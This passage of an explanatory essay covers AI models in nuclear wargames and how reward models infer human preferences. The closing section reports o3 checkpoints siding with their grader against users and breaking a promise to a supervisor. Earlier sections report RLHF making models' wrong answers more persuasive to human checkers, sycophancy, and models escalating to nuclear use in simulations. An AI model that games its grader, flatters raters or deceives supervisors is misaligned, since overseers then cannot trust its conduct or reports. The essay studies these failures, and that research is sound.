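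That is one game each, which is little evidence about whether caution invites attack, and the people playing China were Americans who had heard some of the human committee's discussions. But the result counts against any general rule that language models are more warlike than experts. GPT-4 played in both studies, but it wrote recommendations in one and ticked options on a form in the other. That difference may have affected the results, or this particular committee may have been unusually bold.

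### Experts as judges

In a more recent game, experts judged a model's play. In November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers, in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the UN, a ban on Arctic oil exports, staged video footage and covert underwater operations. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that the attachés and outside specialists on Russia found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic. However, they thought ChatGPT was too logical and measured. It made no nuclear threats, never did anything disproportionate, and at one point proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment.

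The excess rationality resembles what other researchers found with gambles, but it came partly from the game designers' prompt, which penalised escalation and did not mention Vladimir Putin's temperament. The experts' ratings also measure how well ChatGPT matched their idea of Russia. No human team played Russia in the same crisis, so it is unclear whether people would have seemed more convincing.

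### Games that only models play

The other 2026 studies of newer models had no human players. They can show what a model does in a crisis and what changes its behaviour, but not whether people would behave differently.

The best-known wargame of this kind is a nuclear crisis simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

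At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, especially for GPT-5.2. On a scale where nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out war is 1,000, the highest point it reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game it built up a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the 19th. (The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.)

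Payne contrasts the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the taboo that has held among human leaders since 1945. But in Payne's game, the side that takes the more forceful action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins. Those leaders were not acting under such rules. The game's random accidents could also only make a nuclear action more extreme, and one of them turned GPT-5.2's campaign into all-out war in the game just described. People who wanted to win might have escalated in much the same way. We would learn more about that from a few dozen experts playing the same game than from another thousand games between models.

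The goal given to a model may matter as much as the model itself. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Panda and Reddie had suggested instead that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve and has much less on how to back down or accept defeat. League and Dawson did too few runs to decide between the two explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, which may have affected the results.

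A much larger study used single questions instead of games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, in many versions, and asked each question five times. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when North Korea was the country deciding. These rates are far below Payne's, but a game of up to 40 turns gives a model many more chances to choose a nuclear option than one question does.

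All five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation questions. Even a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will repeat it five times in a row only 44% of the time ($0.85^5 \approx 0.44$). Experts would vary too, but the study didn't include any, so it can't show whether the models vary more or less than people.

### What the experts are a benchmark for

A model that matched a group of experts perfectly would still only predict what experts do in a game, which may not be what leaders do in a crisis. Players' decisions can't get anyone killed or lose an election. League and Dawson say that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. In crisis games described in *The Coming Storm*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, most participants felt a pull to escalate even though they expected to gain little from it. If experts are more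 aggressive in games than leaders are in crises, a model that copies them perfectly will be too. The behaviour of real leaders is also an uncertain guide because, as Payne points out, every nuclear crisis we can study ended without nuclear war.

Models also seem to respond differently to a game than to a serious request. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. So both the experts and the models might choose differently outside the game.

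The human benchmark is also imprecise. The experts' figure of 65% in the table has a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 78%, so a model could be exactly right about experts in general and still miss this sample by more than ten points. Estimates for individual sets of conditions are even less precise, because Lamparth's game had eight combinations of conditions and only about six human teams for each. If four of six teams choose sanctions, the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 90%. With so few teams, researchers can't determine the noise ceiling, and each extra team requires another four or five experts.

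### Exploring and forecasting

A model doesn't have to resemble anyone to be useful for exploring possibilities, because people can judge its suggestions for themselves. At George Mason, GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The committee said afterwards that it would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if its staff had raised them. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT invented a legal justification for Russia's presence, and the allies had to debate how to answer it. That was useful practice whether or not Russia would ever make such a claim. Models can also play thousands of games, which no group of experts has time to do.

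Forecasting is more demanding because the frequencies have to be right. Suppose a defence ministry simulates a crisis 1,000 times and 80 of the games end in a nuclear threat. The margin of error is under two percentage points, but it covers only the uncertainty about how often that model produces a threat. If models differ as much on this crisis as they did on Jensen's questions, another model could give 23%, and running more games would not bring either figure closer to what people would do.

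Panda and Reddie go further and call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because these games produce data about language models, not people. That seems right for the existing studies without human players, but a model that matched human teams across many different crises would provide some evidence about people. Payne also says that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. But calibration requires many games with human experts, and simulation is appealing in large part because such games are scarce. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would be enough, because it would still miss "how weird people are".

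Simulated games are also limited as a means of exploration. If simulated pacifists and sociopaths make the same choices, a thousand games may produce much less variety than one would expect from so many. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists a failure of strategic imagination among the dangers of these games. Another danger arises when a language model also acts as referee, because the model then determines both what a country attempts and what results. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military plans or crisis policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

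Panda and Reddie would rather have models write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and sort through the notes afterwards, while people make the decisions. Matlin also sees wargames as a way to test AI systems that may one day advise real officials. A ministry that plans to consult a model during a crisis needs to know that a deadline might make the model's advice far more aggressive, whether or not people would react the same way.

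## Reward models: inferring what people want from what they choose

Models of judges, medics and security experts are built to reproduce what those people decide. Chatbot developers instead ask people to compare pairs of AI outputs, and use the answers to build a reward model, a program that estimates how much people value each output. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model rates higher.

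To infer people's values from their choices, developers have to assume something about how people choose. They usually assume that people tend to pick what they want but sometimes make random mistakes.

### From comparisons to scores

The AI system writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. The reward model, normally another language model, learns from many thousands of these comparisons to give any answer a score, $r$, which is higher for the kind of answer people choose. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the method in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons of short video clips.

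The numbers and the choices are linked by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 1$. A forecaster puts values into the rule and gets choice probabilities out. A developer runs it backwards, starting from the choices and solving for the values:

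$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The reward model should then score the wrong answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The accuracy of the answers affects this difference only if it affects which answer raters choose.

Most pairs get only one rating, too few to solve the equation for each pair, so a computer adjusts the reward model to lower the negative log-likelihood of all the raters' choices together. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, and the push is larger when the reward model gave the choice a low probability. Suppose 60 of 100 choices favour the confident answer. If the reward model starts by giving that answer a 50% chance of being chosen, every push has size 0.5, and the 60 in its favour outweigh the 40 against. When the probability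 reaches 60%, the pushes in favour have shrunk to 0.4 each and those against have grown to 0.6, so each side totals 24 and the score stops rising. The reward model also applies what it has learned to answers nobody has rated, so a preference for confidence can spread from one topic to others.

Developers then train the AI system by reinforcement learning, in which it produces outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original system. If training works perfectly, the final probability of an output $y$ is

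$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original probability and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. Say the original system gave the wrong answer and the right one equally often. With $\kappa = 1$, the trained system gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and it gives the wrong answer 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters has turned into near-uniform behaviour.

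### Answers that please the rater

Raters can reward only the qualities they notice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct answer.

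Training a system on human feedback can make its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested people who had between three and ten minutes to check an answer. After the training, the system's answers were not correct more often, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 for programming problems.

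A commercial product showed the same weakness in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

A reward model that gives flattering answers high scores may predict raters' choices very well, but problems arise when it is used to predict what they would endorse. A rater who picked a confident answer and then learned that it was wrong would presumably want the other one, but the data set contains only the original choice.

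### Three explanations of one choice

One might hope to fix this by working out which choices were mistakes. That turns out to be difficult even for a single gamble. Consider somebody who takes $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. At least three kinds of person would do so:

| Person | Worth of the certain money and the gamble | How they choose | What an assistant should pick for them |
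|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and rational, valuing money by its square root | 54.8 and 50.6 | The better option | The certain $3,000 |
| Biased, valuing only money but treating 80% as 61% | 3,000 and 3,200, misjudged as 2,428 | The option that seems better | The gamble |
| Perverse, valuing only money | 3,000 and 3,200 | Reliably the worse option | The gamble |

More choices would rule out some versions of these people. For example, someone who switches to the $4,000 when both chances of winning are divided by four can't be maximising expected utility. But they could still be choosing rationally if they also value certainty for its own sake, or hate the regret of ending up with nothing.

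The perverse person is harder to get rid of. In the softmax rule, reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every value changes nothing:

$$\beta\,(V_A - V_B) = (-\beta)\,\big((-V_A) - (-V_B)\big)$$

The two sides predict the same probability for every choice, although one describes somebody who pursues what they want and the other somebody who avoids it. Researchers exclude the second by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but doesn't come from the data. The rule also can't distinguish careful people with mild preferences ($\beta = 2$ and a gap of 0.5) from careless people with strong ones ($\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 2). The Bradley-Terry formula sets $\beta$ to 1 for everybody, which leaves this ambiguity unresolved.

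### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the perverse person, at least under the standard mathematical definition of simplicity.

A person can be modelled as a reward $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions. The person's behaviour is then $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$. If there are no limits on what the planner can be, any reward fits the behaviour, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

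Now suppose that the observer looks for the simplest pair, where the complexity $K$ of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd pairs are hard to beat:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does in every situation
- a perfectly perverse planner, with a penalty for doing exactly that
- a planner that ignores rewards, and a person who wants nothing

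To write down any of these, one needs a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. But every other pair, including the true one, also contains a description of the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward produces it. So

$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that don't depend on the person. No sensible explanation can be simpler than the absurd ones by more than a fixed amount. It may well be longer, because it contains something they leave out, namely which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

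The size of the constants depends on the programming language, and one can design a language in which almost any chosen pair is short. A fixed margin might be enough to favour the true pair, but that margin would then result from the choice of language rather than from simplicity.

### Assumptions, other evidence and the model of mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about people that no amount of observation can supply. Everyone already makes such assumptions. When a stranger runs after a bus and misses it, onlookers conclude that the stranger wanted to catch it, and hardly anyone considers that the stranger might have been trying to miss it.

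A language model could perhaps provide these shared assumptions, since GPT-4o interprets other people's choices much as people do. But Liu and colleagues found that people tend to assume others choose rationally. A program that used people's assumptions would include this one, so it would treat some mistakes as evidence of what people want.

Another reply is to collect evidence besides choices. The person who took the $3,000 might say that they couldn't face going home with nothing, which suggests caution, or that 80% had felt like little better than even odds, which suggests bias. Statements are also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and a person who always acted against their own wishes would also describe them falsely. But the mild assumption that people's considered statements about what they want are usually true would rule out many absurd explanations. It would help less with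 raters who don't know why they preferred an answer.

Paul Christiano had raised a related difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation, one would have to work out what the person wants. Christiano considers modelling human error the hard part. Improving the forecast doesn't help, because a perfect forecast of a person reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of which actions are mistakes.

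Theories of choice don't readily show which choices are mistakes and which reflect what people want. Prospect theory predicts that people give losses more weight than gains, but it doesn't establish whether they are wrong to do so. Some economists would correct that weighting and others would respect it, though both could use the same fitted formula.

### What a wrong model of people does to the answer

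Every reward model assumes a somewhat wrong model of people, so the size of the resulting errors matters. Most of the theory about these errors concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from sequences of actions rather than comparisons.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless for the most common models of how people choose. If people follow the softmax rule and the researcher has the wrong $\beta$, the inferred rewards have the wrong scale but still rank plans correctly. Misjudging how much less people care about later rewards than earlier ones can make the ranking wrong. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

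In *Human irrationality* (2021), for example, a short-sighted simulated person moves around a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward, and goes there. A program that assumes the softmax rule infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one, which may be far from true. Across the study's tests, wrongly assuming softmax choice harmed reward inference much more than any difference between kinds of irrationality.

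When the program knew what kind of irrationality it was dealing with, irrational people were sometimes easier to learn from than rational ones. The Bradley-Terry formula partly explains why, because it links how often a person picks the better of two answers to how much better that answer is. If someone picks it 60% of the time, the size of the difference can be estimated, which isn't possible if they always pick it.

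Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if someone designs the bias to do so. But they also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so more accurate human models would reliably lead to better rewards.

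A small error in raters' choices changes the inferred gap between two answers' scores much more when raters nearly all agree. If the share who prefer one answer rises from 60% to 60.1%, the gap grows by 0.004. If the share rises from 99.9% to 99.9999%, also about 0.1 percentage points, the gap doubles from 6.9 to 13.8. A rater who presses the wrong button once in a thousand comparisons therefore hardly affects the scores of answers that divide people, but could halve the gap between a good answer and a terrible one.

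How reassuring the proportional bound is depends on whether the training process behaves like an adversary. Nobody designs the raters' biases, as an adversary might, but reinforcement learning searches for outputs with high scores, and some score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. Reward model errors that would be rare on ordinary text can therefore become common on the text the trained system produces.

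### Raters who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, as though all the raters were one person whose choices vary slightly at random. When raters want different things, the score depends on how training combines their preferences.

Reward models lose information about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose that 90 raters out of 100 prefer a recipe without an allergy warning because it is shorter, and the other 10 have allergies and badly want the warning. The recipe without the warning scores higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The difference would be the same if the 10 only mildly preferred the warning, because each rater's choice records only which recipe they prefer.

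Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the standard method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win against all the others. This can overrule a majority. Imagine that 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C, that the other 45 rank them B, C, A, and that every pair is compared equally often:

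| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% and 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% and 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% and 0% | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do. If the developers had left out C, A would have won. As in the example of the sandbags and the sea wall, including an option that nobody ends up choosing changes the choice between the other two.

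Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can use a wide range as a sign that raters disagree. Developers could instead try to learn what each rater wants, but this may be hard. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, tried to predict which of two AI responses a rater would prefer and was wrong 34% of the time. Sorting raters into groups with different tastes didn't help, and giving a language model the rater's own past reasoning changed the accuracy by about one percentage point. In the gambling competitions, too, a long record of someone's choices predicted their later choices little better than the average person's choices did.

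### Building human biases into training

If the softmax rule doesn't describe people well, developers could use a better model of how people choose. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). In one example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A program that assumes rational choice concludes that the person prefers doughnuts. A program that allows for temptation can conclude that they prefer the café, especially if on other days they take a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. It can make this inference only because its designers gave it a model of how temptation affects choices.

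A more widely used method takes its name from the founders of prospect theory. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization in *KTO* (2024). It needs no pairs, only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each output, and it skips the separate reward model. For each output, let $r$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the system has become to produce it since training began, and let $z$ be a reference point based on how far the system has moved overall. Training then tries to increase

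$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\beta(r - z)) & \text{for outputs people liked} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z - r)) & \text{for outputs people disliked} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. As in prospect theory, outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain matters less. With $\beta = 1$ and both multipliers at 1, a liked output one unit above the reference point contributes 0.73, two units 0.88 and four units 0.98. The method matched or beat training on pairs for language models with 1 to 30 billion weights, despite the simpler feedback.

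That success is little evidence for or against prospect theory itself. The method has no decision weights for probabilities, its curve differs from the one Tversky and Kahneman fitted, and its standard setting makes the two multipliers equal, which leaves out the extra weight on losses. In the doughnut program, Evans and his coauthors used a model of bias to infer what people wanted despite their mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead used one to describe how people value outputs, so that training could produce more of what they value. Their method will therefore reinforce a confident wrong answer if raters give it a thumbs-up.

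### Can a model stand in for expert raters?

Some outputs are too difficult for ordinary raters to judge, and there are too few experts to judge them all, so developers would like language models to compare them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they can, using proposals for AI safety research, where no one can look up which proposal is better.

They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two who had discussed the same question separately:

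| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, where the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Experienced researchers therefore agreed on an ordinary pair of proposals about half the time, as expected by chance. The final set includes only pairs that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart, including pairs of proposals written for different questions. The 77% figure estimates how well an expert would do on these selected pairs, and doesn't show that experts judge proposals that well in general.

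The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure could easily be off by ten points, so most of the models' scores are hard to tell apart from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

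Baig and colleagues found two biases that explain part of the gap. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

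In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One of the study's authors agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is hardly enough to form a considered opinion. The test also can't show that the experts were right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

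Where experiments do produce a score, models have already overtaken experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, with a separate program to write the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and Opus 5.5 did not take part in the August test. But the contrast is what one would expect if models improve fastest where results can be checked during training. It suggests that models may be least able to replace human raters on the questions where developers have nothing else to rely on.

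### Systems that aim at the grader

Even with an accurate reward model, the trained system could learn the wrong goal. It might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, meaning the reward model or other automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, systems with either goal behave identically. This is the identification problem again, because we can't infer the AI system's goal from its choices, just as we couldn't infer a person's wishes from theirs.

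Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two, which was to change what the system believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In the other version, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy writes the first style, the difference

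$$R(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't})$$

is positive for a system that sides with the grader and negative for one that sides with users. The researchers had to set the two against each other because in early trials, models that learned what one party preferred often inferred that the others preferred it too. They checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right one.

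They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the balance between the two sides changed comparatively little.

The researchers also replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

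| Version of o3 | Believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the least honest when it believed one thing about the grader and the most honest when it believed another. A second test, in which a model could falsify a report, had similar results.

Two of the four main coding tests gave mixed evidence for the upward trend, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. They examined several other explanations for the change, including that later versions might absorb the documents better, and found that none accounted for it. The results come from one training run of a 2025 model, before any safety training, so finished products may behave differently.

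But developers can't safely assume that safety training removes the tendency. If they penalise broken promises, a system that aims to score well with the grader may learn only that this grader rewards honesty. It would then keep its promises in every test, as the late version of o3 mostly did when it expected honesty to be rewarded.
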